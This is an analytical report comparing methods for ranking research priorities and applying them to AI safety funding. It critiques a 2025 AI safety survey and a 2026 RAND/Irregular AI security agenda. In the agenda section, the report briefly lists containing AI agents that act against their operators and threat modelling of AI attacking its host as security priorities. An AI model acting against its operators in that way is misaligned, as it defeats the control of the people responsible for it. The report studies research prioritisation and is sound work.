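Sutherland's annual horizon scans have a different purpose. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for important threats and opportunities that a field has not yet properly recognised. In the latest global scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 26 scored 96 issues, discussed the top 35 at a workshop and settled on 15. These include the possible effects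 of appetite-suppressing drugs on land use.

A small panel can draw on many people outside it. In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, each of 18 experts collected up to five issues by asking colleagues, reading recent papers and searching the news and social media.

A horizon scan would help an AI safety funder notice research areas missing from a list. It would be less useful for dividing money among familiar areas, because horizon scans exclude well-known problems, however serious.

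### How many scorers a ranking needs

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, used data from the newborn health exercise to test how much a ranking depends on who happens to reply. They drew random samples from the 91 scorers, putting each person back after every draw. They made 1,000 samples of each size, from 15 people to 90, and compared the resulting rankings with the original.

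| Scorers in the sample | Typical agreement with the full group's ranking |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 of the top 20 questions |
| 45 | Rank correlation of 0.95 across all 205 questions |
| 55 | 15 of the top 20 questions |
| 90 | 16 of the top 20 questions |

About two of the top 20 questions would overlap by chance. Adding scorers beyond 45 to 55 made little difference. But even samples of 90 scorers typically matched only 16 of the top 20, so a funder can infer little from whether a question ranked 18th or 23rd.

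The 2025 AI survey does not meet this standard even though it had 53 respondents, because only about five of them rated each research area. In the newborn health exercise, the scorers received all 205 questions. The test did not cover groups as small as five, but its results for groups of 15 scorers suggest that such small groups would reproduce a ranking poorly.

The test was also limited to a single dataset, and it can't show what the 509 people who received the list but did not score it would have said. The mix of scorers mattered too, since those in rich countries and those in poorer ones agreed on only eight of their top 20 questions. Small groups always differ somewhat by chance, but Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens think a real difference of opinion contributed.

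Separate exercises on the same subject are a tougher test, because the organisers and wording differ as well as the participants. Heazell and colleagues compared their list with the British one from 2015 and an Australian one from 2025. All three include unexplained stillbirths and what to do when a baby's movements change. The newest list adds questions about AI and smart watches, negligence, and whether medical staff listen to women. The overlap suggests that these partnerships pick up lasting concerns. Unfortunately, it also means that ten years of research had not settled some of the most important questions.

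### Whether funders and researchers followed the lists

A stable list of priorities can still have no effect if funders don't share them. In 2009 the WHO showed funding organisations the 50 top priorities from five CHNRI exercises on child deaths. Sixteen of their representatives ranked the priorities by how likely their organisations were to fund them, and divided an imaginary $100 among the priorities. Rudan reports that the funders' preferences often differed from the researchers', and that different types of funder also disagreed with one another.

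Yoshida, Martines and colleagues write that an evaluation then under way showed donors, policymakers and researchers paying more attention to the WHO's priorities. However, the WHO had run the priority-setting exercises itself, and outsiders had little data to check this claim. Agravat, Loucaides and colleagues found no earlier systematic analysis of worldwide funding for research on newborn health and stillbirths when they prepared *Research funding for newborn health and stillbirths, 2011–20* (2023).

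There is better evidence on the James Lind Alliance, and it is fairly discouraging. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who between them knew of 25 partnerships. Researchers tended to cite a partnership's top ten priorities to support studies they already planned. The interviewers heard of nobody who had changed their plans to take up a priority or dropped a project because it wasn't on a list. Only three of the 20 were interviewed as researchers who had worked with a list, so such cases may exist, but they are unlikely to be common.

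Funders told the interviewers that a top ten was one of many influences. Some issued calls for research on the priorities, with mixed results. One call attracted no workable proposal because the funder had worded it badly without consulting the partnership. Others drew a poor response, which some interviewees attributed to a lack of researchers with the right skills or interest. AI safety funders could have the same problem if a ranking favours an area in which few people work.

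In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) matched 452 British grants, worth nearly £113 million, to the 23 priorities set by a partnership on children's cancer. Studies of more effective and gentler treatments accounted for £94 million. Five priorities received no funding, including a better experience of being in hospital, which the children had ranked first.

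The large sum for the top priority does not show that funders followed the list. Finding better treatments is such a broad aim that it covers most cancer research, and the grants go back to January 2020, before the partnership had agreed its priorities. The five priorities with no recorded funding are more informative, although 17 of the funders approached declined or did not reply and may have funded some of that work.

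In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues checked the 100 questions in a similar way. They asked 222 people to rate how relevant the questions were and counted the review articles on each. More relevant questions tended to have received more attention, but the correlation was weak, at 0.29. Twenty-one questions had above-average relevance and below-average attention. The comparison can't show whether the list affected how much attention the questions received, because it includes no questions that Sutherland's group had left out.

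The most encouraging case comes from children's emergency medicine. A network of hospital researchers in Britain and Ireland surveyed its members in a two-stage Delphi process and published the 60 questions they chose in 2015. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026), large studies have since addressed most of them. The network had an advantage over most organisers because the people who chose the questions also ran studies. The drawback was that patients and families had no say, and the members may have favoured their own plans.

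### Whether the horizon scans proved right

After ten years, the conservation scanners reviewed their first 15 issues in *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019). They found that five issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a respectable result for issues that few people were discussing at the time. But the scanners judged their own work, and the count leaves out important developments they failed to foresee. It also doesn't show how well a simpler method would have done, such as asking one well-read conservationist to name 15 issues.

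Some forecasts may turn out wrong because they helped prevent what they predicted. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) gives the example of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements partly averted. Anyone who later checks a list of AI risks will also find it hard to tell whether a risk that didn't occur was averted or was always unlikely.

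### Reporting an exercise properly

Readers can judge a ranking only if its organisers explain how they produced it, and many don't. Tong and colleagues cite a review of 84 priority-setting exercises on long-term illness in children, of which only 50 reported how they had collected and prioritised topics.

The REPRISE guideline lists 31 items that organisers should report. Most would suit an AI safety exercise unchanged. They include who ran the exercise and who paid for it, how many people of each type took part, how the organisers merged or dropped topics, whether they checked for existing answers, and how they plan to find out whether the priorities had any effect. Heazell and colleagues followed the guideline and published their protocol before the first survey opened.

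O'Brien and colleagues already report much of this. They stated the threshold for their shortlist, as REPRISE recommends, but then misapplied it, so the guideline would not have prevented their mistake. Tong and colleagues themselves say that the guideline is not a measure of quality.

### What the 2025 AI survey used and what it lacked

Like CHNRI, the AI survey uses one list, fixed criteria, separate scoring and a "don't know" option. The table shows how the two procedures differ.

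| | Newborn health (CHNRI) | UK stillbirth (James Lind Alliance) | Conservation scan, 2026 | AI safety survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed items | 132 invited experts | Anyone affected, and professionals | The panel | The authors, with advice from about 15 specialists |
| Who judged them | 91 experts | 441 people, then a workshop of 30 | 26 panellists | 53 specialists, about five per area |
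| Rounds of judging | One | A survey, then a workshop | Two, with discussion in between | One |
| Affected people | No separate group of parents | At every stage | Practitioners and policymakers | No separate group |
| Weights | Optional, but equal here | None, but each group had to support a question | None reported | None |

Without open submission, nobody could rate the 16 research directions that respondents found missing. If the authors had asked everyone they invited for ideas first, some of the 16 would probably have been on the list.

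A second round would have been most useful where specialists disagreed, as they did over the security of hardware and data centres. Raters who gave low scores could have explained why, and the others could have reconsidered. Even if nobody had changed their mind, a funder would have learned what the dispute was about. A second round can't make up for a shortage of raters, however, because it adds no new people, and raters who have exchanged views are no longer independent.

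The affected people are harder to identify in AI safety, because a catastrophe could affect anyone. The most practical equivalent of the clinicians in a James Lind Alliance partnership would be people who use the results, such as those who defend hospital networks or screen orders for synthetic DNA. They know which tools they lack, even though they may not know which interpretability method is promising. People with direct experience of the harm are easier to find for questions about fairness or privacy.

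The lack of weights is the easiest omission to fix, because O'Brien and colleagues published the mean importance and tractability of every ranked area. A funder who cares more about one criterion than the other can therefore recalculate the ranking without surveying anyone again.

Neither of the two published rankings of AI safety research fully follows one of the older procedures. The 2026 workshop on AI security comes closer to Sutherland's approach than the survey does, because it gathered views in interviews before experts met to refine them.

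### Whether AI moves too fast for these methods

The James Lind Alliance accepted the stillbirth partnership in June 2024, and the partnership held its final workshop 17 months later. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Tong and colleagues mention suggestions to repeat priority-setting exercises only every three to five years, and an AI safety funder who copied that timetable would often work from an outdated list.

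The individual steps take much less time, though. The first stillbirth survey was open for nine weeks and the second for about a month. The newborn health scorers needed eight weeks. Even with a single round of ratings, the AI survey took about seven months from the review of its draft list to publication. An open call for research areas and a second round might have added three or four months.

Language models could speed up merging hundreds of submissions and searching for existing answers. Rudan writes that AI can now assist with every step of CHNRI. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* compares the ranking by 42 experts with ChatGPT's output and treats the similarities as confirmation of the experts' priorities. This agreement is weak support, because the model learned from much the same literature as the experts. Using a model to sort submissions is less risky,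 because people can check its work against the originals.

The 2026 edition of conservation's annual horizon scan was the 17th, which shows that a panel can keep to a yearly schedule. AI safety organisers could run a small update each year, inviting proposals for new research areas and rescoring existing ones where the technology has changed, and repeat the full exercise less often.

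## Ranking by workshop: the 2026 AI security agenda

The other published ranking came out in July 2026. Gekker and colleagues produced it for RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They cover only AI security, which for them includes protecting AI systems, containing AI agents that act against their operators, and dealing with how AI changes hacking and defence. But they go beyond research, and half of their 18 final priorities concern strategy, policy or cooperation between governments and companies, which the 2025 survey left out.

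### How the organisers gathered the scores

The organisers invited 30 senior specialists to hour-long scoping interviews, and five took part. Notes from the interviews contributed to a list of 60 possible projects.

Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They had the list in advance and proposed additions, and the organisers merged duplicates, which left 68 projects. Each participant rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5, with blanks allowed, before discussing the reasons in small groups. Gekker and colleagues describe no second round of scoring, so the discussion probably didn't affect the ratings.

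Seven other specialists estimated how much effort each project would take. Effort included money, organisational complexity and the need for coordination. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project. They ignored anything too small to make substantial progress, such as student projects.

### From ratings to cost-effectiveness

The organisers did not average the importance ratings as they stood. To match the wording of the scoring guide, they replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4. They then calculated:

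cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing projects + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project that a funder might start. Gekker and colleagues assume that all projects with the same aim share the value of that aim equally, so a new project alongside nine others gets a tenth of the credit. This is reasonable for a glossary, since a second one adds little. It probably undervalues new research projects, because research teams build on each other's results.

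Outsiders cannot fully recalculate the scores, because the effort ratings and the counts of existing projects are unpublished. However, dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the two combined. For a hub of security resources, this is 8.75 ÷ 2.29, or about 3.8. For confidential computing, it is 42.73 ÷ 0.02, or between about 1,700 and 2,850 allowing for rounding. With a five-point effort scale, the figure could be this large only if the researchers had found more than 300 existing projects, so the organisers probably stretched the effort scale too.

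### Two top tens

| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | Security resource hub | 2.29 |
| 2 | Information and incident sharing | 46.75 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | Incident response playbooks | 1.00 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 |
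| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Threat modelling of AI attacking its host | 0.65 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | Information and incident sharing | 0.59 |
| 7 | Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | AI security standards | 0.54 |
| 8 | Tamper-proof module for model weights | 35.54 | Analysis of effects on society | 0.53 |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | 35.20 | Standard taxonomy | 0.51 |
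| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | Background checks for sensitive staff | 0.48 |

The deterrence strategy would set out how the United States responds when another country steals or sabotages American AI systems, for instance with sanctions. Think tanks could do the preliminary work, but only senior officials could adopt the strategy. The resource hub would be an open collection of guidance and training materials that a small team could set up. Red-teaming means hiring people to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it.

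Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* attributes the difference between the lists to the kind of work involved. The cost-effective priorities are mostly shared tools that the field lacks, while the important ones tend to need governments or deep technical research. This explanation is fair, but the scoring formula also matters. Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies about fivefold, while the combined figure for effort and existing work varies more than 400-fold. The cost-effectiveness list therefore mainly ranks projects by how easy and uncrowded they are.

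The cost-effectiveness list also omits assessment and auditing protocols, which are ways to check how well an AI company protects its systems. Their score of 1.74 should place them second, and they were the only one of the 68 projects whose scores put it in both top tens. Gekker and colleagues left them off the printed list and added background checks, which had come eleventh, to restore the balance between the lists after merging three projects on information sharing. A note in the appendix acknowledges the omission, but anyone who reads only the summary will miss what may be the best candidate in the exercise.

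### How much depends on one vote

Gekker and colleagues don't report how many people rated each project, but readers can work out the ratings from the published means and standard deviations. Between 8 and 14 people rated each of the 20 projects. Because a 5 counts for so much, ranking the projects by importance gives the same order as ranking them by the share of raters who gave a 5.

Nine people rated the deterrence strategy, which ranked first. Four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. If one of those 5s had been a 4, deterrence would have dropped to sixth. On the ordinary five-point scale it averages 4.00, while confidential computing has the highest average of the 20 projects, at 4.36. Information sharing came second because five of 12 raters gave a 5 to its highest-scoring part, the sharing of government intelligence with AI companies.

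The resource hub's position is even more fragile. Of its 12 raters, one gave it a 5, one a 4, and the other ten a 3 or less. If the 5 had been a 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to 0.33, too low for the top ten. The same is true of the incident response playbooks, the analysis of effects on society and the taxonomy, which received exactly one 5 each, and the same person could have given all four 5s.

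The hub would still have the highest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects if the organisers had used the ordinary five-point average, because it takes so little effort. But its five-point average is only 2.75, below the midpoint, which gives little reason to think that most of the experts considered it valuable.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the stretched scale may amplify extreme ratings. There is a reason to stretch it, because the most important project in a field may well be worth ten times as much as a merely useful one, and averaging on a five-point scale hides this difference. But with so few raters, the organisers should have published the ranking on both scales. They published scores for only 20 of the 68 projects, so readers can't see which of the others would have ranked higher without the stretching.

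### Authors who sell what they recommend

Seven of the 18 priorities match what the authors' companies sell. Irregular's disclosure lists four: red-teaming specifications, assessment protocols, public-private partnerships and security standards. Two of the three authors from Irregular co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another author, Everett Smith, did the work while at RAND and is a co-founder of Watertight AI, a start-up whose tools monitor AI agents. The disclosure links that business to the priorities on risk management, permissions and formal verification. It doesn't mention Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that employs another author.

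Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and reviewed the chapters. To manage these conflicts of interest, RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations. It asked them whether the method could favour the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues don't report what the reviewers concluded or what changed as a result.

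The scores show no obvious sign of manipulation. Assessment protocols are one of Irregular's services, and the organisers left them off the list even though they had scored high enough for second place. A conflict of interest could have had more effect on how the organisers worded the projects, because fewer existing projects count against a narrowly worded one. For example, many companies already offer red-teaming, but the project on the list was to write specifications for a top-tier version.

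The organisers also had discretion after the scoring. The workshop ranked broad priorities, and individual authors then wrote chapters proposing specific work, which no panel scored. The red-teaming chapter suggests criteria for approving elite teams in advance and explicit minimum budgets for the exercises, both of which would suit a company already in that market. A funder interested in any of the seven priorities should ask someone with no commercial interest whether the proposed project is the right one.

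### Workshop or questionnaire

The workshop had 14 participants, far fewer than the 2025 survey, but it collected more ratings per project because every participant could rate every project. This also makes scores easier to compare, since a generous rater raises scores across specialisms rather than in just one. It may also reduce the effect of participants favouring their own fields.

The disadvantage is that people rate projects outside their expertise. Three of the 14 participants had a background in AI policy and national security but not in cybersecurity, and the list included tamper-resistant chips. Participants could leave a project blank, and five did so for the deterrence strategy. Fourteen people is also a small panel for a stable ranking. In the test by Yoshida and colleagues, groups of 15 only partly reproduced the full panel's top 20, even though the scale used there limited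 the influence of a single answer more tightly.

The organisers picked the participants through professional networks and drew up 60 of the projects before the workshop began. The people involved are therefore a fairly close-knit group. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) came out of a meeting that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, convened with RAND and Palo Alto Networks, and two of its authors also worked on the 2026 agenda. If both documents recommend the same thing, a funder should not count them as two independent opinions.

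Deferring to senior colleagues in a discussion is risky. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which years of experience and publication records predicted accuracy poorly. The 14 participants scored the projects before discussing them, so a famous colleague could influence which projects reached the list but had little chance to sway the ratings. This also meant that nobody could correct a score after learning that they had misunderstood a project.

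The IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) avoids this choice. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers, then answer alone again, and the organisers combine the second answers. It resembles Delphi but adds a conversation between the rounds. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, which covers AI and national security, 33 participants used it to score issues. Their scores stayed anonymous in both rounds, and the organisers did not push for consensus. The AI security workshop could have done the same by asking for a second set of ratings at the end.

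Jiang and colleagues report that meeting in person keeps experts engaged and tends to take less time overall, but travel is expensive and busy people stay away. Email is cheap and convenient, but engagement drops. They recommend live video sessions, and in their own work they offered experts a choice of three dates.

### The overlap with the 2025 survey

Only the agenda's technical priorities can be compared with the survey's research areas, and the clearest matches concern the protection of model weights.

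Confidential computing ranked fourth on importance at the workshop and also scored highly in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, at 4.57 out of 5. The tamper-proof module ranked eighth at the workshop. Its nearest equivalent in the survey, weight security and key management, scored 4.50, but that area is broader and also includes encryption.

Chip makers and cloud companies already sell confidential computing, but its security depends on dozens of hardware and software components, any of which an attacker might break. The proposed module would replace these components with a single device that stores the weights, runs the model and has no general-purpose software to attack. Gekker and colleagues expect it to take several years, and even a perfect module would not stop someone from training a copy on the model's answers.

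Both groups of experts considered this work very important, but they seem to disagree about its prospects. The survey's raters were mildly optimistic that both areas are tractable. At the workshop, confidential computing scored lowest on cost-effectiveness among the 20 published projects, at 0.02, and the module scored 0.03.

Much of this gap may come from differences in what the survey and the workshop asked. The survey did not cover neglectedness. The workshop's formula penalises crowded areas, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic are already developing confidential computing for their models. Because the effort scores are unpublished, readers cannot tell how much of the low score reflects difficulty rather than crowding.

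Some work in this area may still be within reach of a funder with $10 million, despite the 0.02. Gekker and colleagues describe smaller projects that large companies have left undone, such as a common way to verify that sealed hardware from different manufacturers is genuine and correctly set up. The workshop did not score that project separately, so the case for funding it has to rest on the technical argument.

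## Deciding what the experts are asked to judge

Confidential computing looked like a reasonable investment in the survey and a poor one at the workshop, partly because the two panels answered different questions. How organisers word the questions can move a research area far up or down the list. A formula from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, shows which judgements a funder needs.

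### The three-factor formula

A funder ultimately wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. Because this is hard to estimate in one go, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three factors. The organisation, a non-profit that gives careers advice, built on earlier work by Coefficient Giving. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", but the idea is the same:

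- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. The percentage of the problem solved cancels because it is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness.

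Suppose, for example, that solving a problem completely would save 1,000 lives, or 10 lives for each per cent solved. The researchers working on it have $20 million, and every 1 per cent added to their budget solves another 0.1 per cent of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 5 per cent increase, so it saves 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5 lives. If the researchers already had $200 million, the same $1 million would be an increase of only 0.5 per cent, and saving one life would cost $2 million.

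Existing funding matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a series of posts on prioritising research, argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit often grows roughly with the logarithm of the money spent. Each doubling of spending then produces roughly the same progress, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves about as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

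### How the promise score differs from the formula

O'Brien and colleagues also multiplied importance by tractability, but they measured both as levels of agreement. In the formula, the same progress does twice as much good in an area with twice the importance, but a mean of 4 in the survey does not imply twice the good of a mean of 2. The highest promise score is less than five times the lowest, though the real differences could be far greater. For example, 80,000 Hours estimates that annual spending is about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, so neglectedness alone can vary more than a thousandfold.

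The lack of a neglectedness question matters less because the survey's tractability statement specifies $10 million of extra funding. Tractability times neglectedness gives the percentage of the problem solved per extra dollar, and a tractability rating for a fixed sum comes close to measuring this. An extra $10 million would triple the budget of a $5 million field but add 1 per cent to the budget of a $1 billion field, and a well-informed rater would allow for the difference. Multiplying that rating by a separate neglectedness score would count neglectedness twice.

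However, raters can only allow for current funding if they know what it is, and the questionnaire gave no figures. Open Philanthropy, for example, had already awarded $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. Raters who knew this might have doubted that another $10 million would make much difference, while others might have thought the field was short of money. Organisers could reduce this problem by showing everyone the same rough estimate of current funding.

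The tractability statement also puts long shots at a disadvantage, because it requires "measurable" progress. 80,000 Hours gives a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10 per cent reduction in it. But a respondent who saw a 10 per cent chance of solving the problem could hardly agree that the money "would lead to" measurable progress, since it would probably produce none.

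Neither statement covers whether anyone would adopt the results. Experts rate importance on the assumption that the results would be adopted, so a method too expensive for any company to use could still get a 5. CHNRI scorers judge adoption separately when they say whether health services could deliver a treatment.

One remedy is to ask for rough quantities. 80,000 Hours previously scored solvability in qualitative terms, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains. It now estimates the share of a problem that doubling the effort would solve, using bands a factor of ten apart, from 0.01 per cent to 100 per cent. An AI safety questionnaire could use the same bands for the share of an area's problems that $10 million would solve. The answers would be crude, and 80,000 Hours treats even a thirtyfold difference between two problems' combined scores as a close call.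 But they would estimate what the funder wants to know and show very large differences between areas.

### More than 100 deaths or $10 billion

O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or $10 billion, a concrete standard that experts from different backgrounds could apply. They point out that nuclear regulators also set numerical safety goals.

The threshold probably works against privacy and fairness research. Deaths and economic losses don't capture much of the harm someone suffers when their medical records leak or a biased model rejects their loan application. A privacy researcher could consider their field vital and still disagree with the statement. No privacy or fairness area had enough raters to get a score, so the results don't show whether this happened.

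Some specialists do think that discrimination is deadly enough to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on MIT's study of 24 AI risks, quotes an expert who doubted that affordable precautions could keep the toll of AI discrimination below 100 lives over five years, or its cost below $20 billion a year. Another participant described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. This participant asked whether to compare the resulting deaths with those expected under a better test, which the same patients might not be able to afford.

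The survey's statement doesn't specify whether the 100 deaths have to occur in one event or can add up over years, or what to compare them with. The answers can determine whether discrimination counts as severe harm, though they make no difference for an engineered pandemic.

The threshold also doesn't separate severe harm from catastrophe, since an accident that kills 101 people and human extinction both exceed it. A funder concerned mainly with extinction can't tell which a rater had in mind. Saeri and colleagues planned to count losses above $10 billion as catastrophic. They raised the figure to $100 billion because people in their pilot thought $10 billion was too low, and estimates of some current damage already exceeded it.

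The survey and the MIT study also weigh deaths against money differently. In the survey, 100 deaths are equivalent to $10 billion, or $100 million per death. In the MIT study, a million deaths are equivalent to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Neither team meant to set a price on a life, but relative to deaths, the threshold for economic harm is a thousand times lower in the MIT study.

A broader scale would give privacy and fairness risks a better chance of ranking highly. Saeri and colleagues included ten kinds of harm, among them unequal treatment, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. This meant treating different kinds of harm as equally severe, and some of the equivalences are doubtful. They concede that permanent authoritarian rule, which they matched with one million deaths, might belong with 100 million. The scale also had no column for harm to AI systems, although one of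 the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to interpret its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

### Two years

The two-year limit puts slow research at a disadvantage, but there is a case for the limit. O'Brien and colleagues cite heads of AI companies who expected AI to match human performance in many fields within two to five years. If they were right, research that takes ten years to produce results may come too late.

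The limit explains only part of theory's low ranking. It applies to tractability, and some theoretical areas scored lower on importance than on tractability. Double descent, a puzzle about why very large models can make fewer errors than medium-sized ones, averaged 2.00 for importance and 3.33 for tractability. A perfect 5 for tractability would have raised it only from 74th to 64th.

The time limit may have mattered more for formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a safety requirement. Formal verification scored 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. If a longer period had raised its tractability score to 4, it would have ranked 27th instead of 54th. Organisers with enough raters could estimate the effect of their time limit by asking half of them about two years and the other half about five.

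### Ten million dollars

Asking experts to compare research areas at a fixed budget favours work that can start small. An academic group can build and run a new set of hacking tests for $10 million, but a team designing secure hardware may spend that much before it has a chip to test. 80,000 Hours says that returns usually diminish but might increase at very small scales. If so, a funder can infer little from the first $10 million about what the next $90 million would achieve.

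The following figures are invented. They show how a larger budget can reverse the order of two areas.

| | Hacking tests | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Units of harm prevented by a complete solution | 100 | 300 |
| Share solved with $10 million | 20% | 2% |
| Harm prevented with $10 million | 20 | 6 |
| Share solved with $100 million | 40% | 50% |
| Harm prevented with $100 million | 40 | 150 |

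With $10 million, the tests prevent more than three times as much harm as the hardware, but with $100 million, the hardware prevents almost four times as much as the tests.

A funder with $100 million still shouldn't automatically pay for the hardware. If there were ten areas as good as the hacking tests, giving each $10 million would prevent 200 units of harm, compared with 150 for the hardware. A big programme therefore has to prevent more harm than the best set of small grants, which is harder than outperforming one area with an oversized budget.

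Organisers could ask about tractability twice, for example assuming a budget of $10 million over two years and then $100 million over five. To keep the questionnaire short, they could limit this to categories where budget size is likely to matter, such as hardware. The second answer would show whether an area scored low because the smaller sum was inadequate or because of an obstacle that money can't remove.

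### Rating risks instead of research

The MIT study was a three-round Delphi exercise, run between September and November 2025, in which experts judged risks rather than research. It had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, but each risk still had at least 34 raters.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no further precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take affordable ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks rated most severe.

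| Risk | No further precautions | Affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The drop between the columns is not a reliable measure of how tractable each risk is for research. Competitive dynamics would look the most promising of the four, as its probability fell by more than half, but the precautions the experts had in mind could include laws and treaties, and nobody asked them what research would contribute. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the precautions brief, so different experts may have imagined different policies. They also note that risks with a high starting figure have more room to fall.

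Researchers may be able to do little about a grave risk. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Only a few institutes study how to prevent its causes, but many scientists think progress would be very hard. In the MIT study, one expert called the concentration of power perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the companies that build AI are often best placed to benefit from it. The expert doubted that technical measures alone could reverse this concentration. Saeri and colleagues list not asking about tractability as one of their study's limitations.

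One piece of research may also help against several risks. Better protection of model weights, for example, could make it harder to steal a model and use it for cyberattacks or weapons development. A funder who looks for a separate project to address each of the highest-ranked risks could overlook this kind of work.

Risk ratings are still useful for estimating importance. An interpretability researcher may have no special insight into the chance of an engineered pandemic, so organisers could ask people who study epidemics or cybercrime how large each risk is, then ask technical researchers how much of it their area could remove. Organisers would need to treat the first group's estimates with some caution, because specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do.

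### Research that also speeds up AI

Some safety research may also help developers build more powerful AI. One respondent feared this about forecasting new abilities, the survey's top-ranked area. Regulators could use the forecasts to learn of a dangerous ability in advance, but a company could also use them to decide which training run is worth paying for.

The area's perfect score for importance doesn't show whether its three raters allowed for this drawback. One person may take "a reduction in risk" to mean the overall effect, including any help to developers, while another may consider only the safety benefits.

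The promise score can't represent research that does more harm than good. Its lowest possible value is 1, and higher tractability always raises it, even though faster progress in a harmful area would do more harm. To score such research properly, organisers need an importance scale that goes below zero, like the one used at the AI security workshop.

The simplest change would be to add "after allowing for any help it gives to attackers or to developers of more dangerous AI" to the importance statement, but then the funder couldn't tell whether a low score meant that raters thought the work was useless or risky. It would be more informative to add a separate statement, such as "Progress in this area would advance dangerous capabilities more than it would improve protection against them." The statement needs to compare the two effects because a lot of safety research makes AI more useful. Better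 monitoring, for instance, lets companies give their agents more work. If the statement mentioned only capabilities, raters might agree with it for most of the list.

Experts should also judge the effect of extra money rather than the value of the whole area. Cotton-Barratt recommends comparing outcomes with and without an additional investment. For example, AI companies already study how abilities grow with model size, because they need to plan expensive training runs. A grant to outsiders might therefore add little to what developers know, while giving regulators information they would otherwise lack. It might also produce a discovery the companies had missed. Raters should have space to explain which of these outcomes they expect.

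With only three or four raters per area, averaging the answers could hide a well-founded warning from one of them. A funder would do better to treat any serious concern as a reason to look more closely before making a grant. It might then choose the recipients carefully, as the worried respondent suggested, rather than reject the research. For tests of weapons knowledge, a funder could also require researchers to keep the most detailed questions private.

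## Drawing up the list of research areas

Organisers settle part of a ranking before any expert has answered, by choosing what goes on the list and what to call it. The list can affect the result in four ways:

- An area that the organisers leave out cannot win.
- A topic that they split into several areas has several chances to place high.
- A broad label lets each rater picture the part they like best.
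- A label that names a danger, such as "deception", may score higher than one that names a technique, such as "circuit analysis".

Psychologists have tested omission and splitting in some detail, though with probability estimates rather than research ratings. There is less evidence on labels.

### Experiments on missing and divided options

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The diagram had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a diagram that lacked three of the branches. The cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that branch grew only half as much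 as it should have. People who weren't mechanics overlooked even more. A branch also seemed more important when the researchers split it in two.

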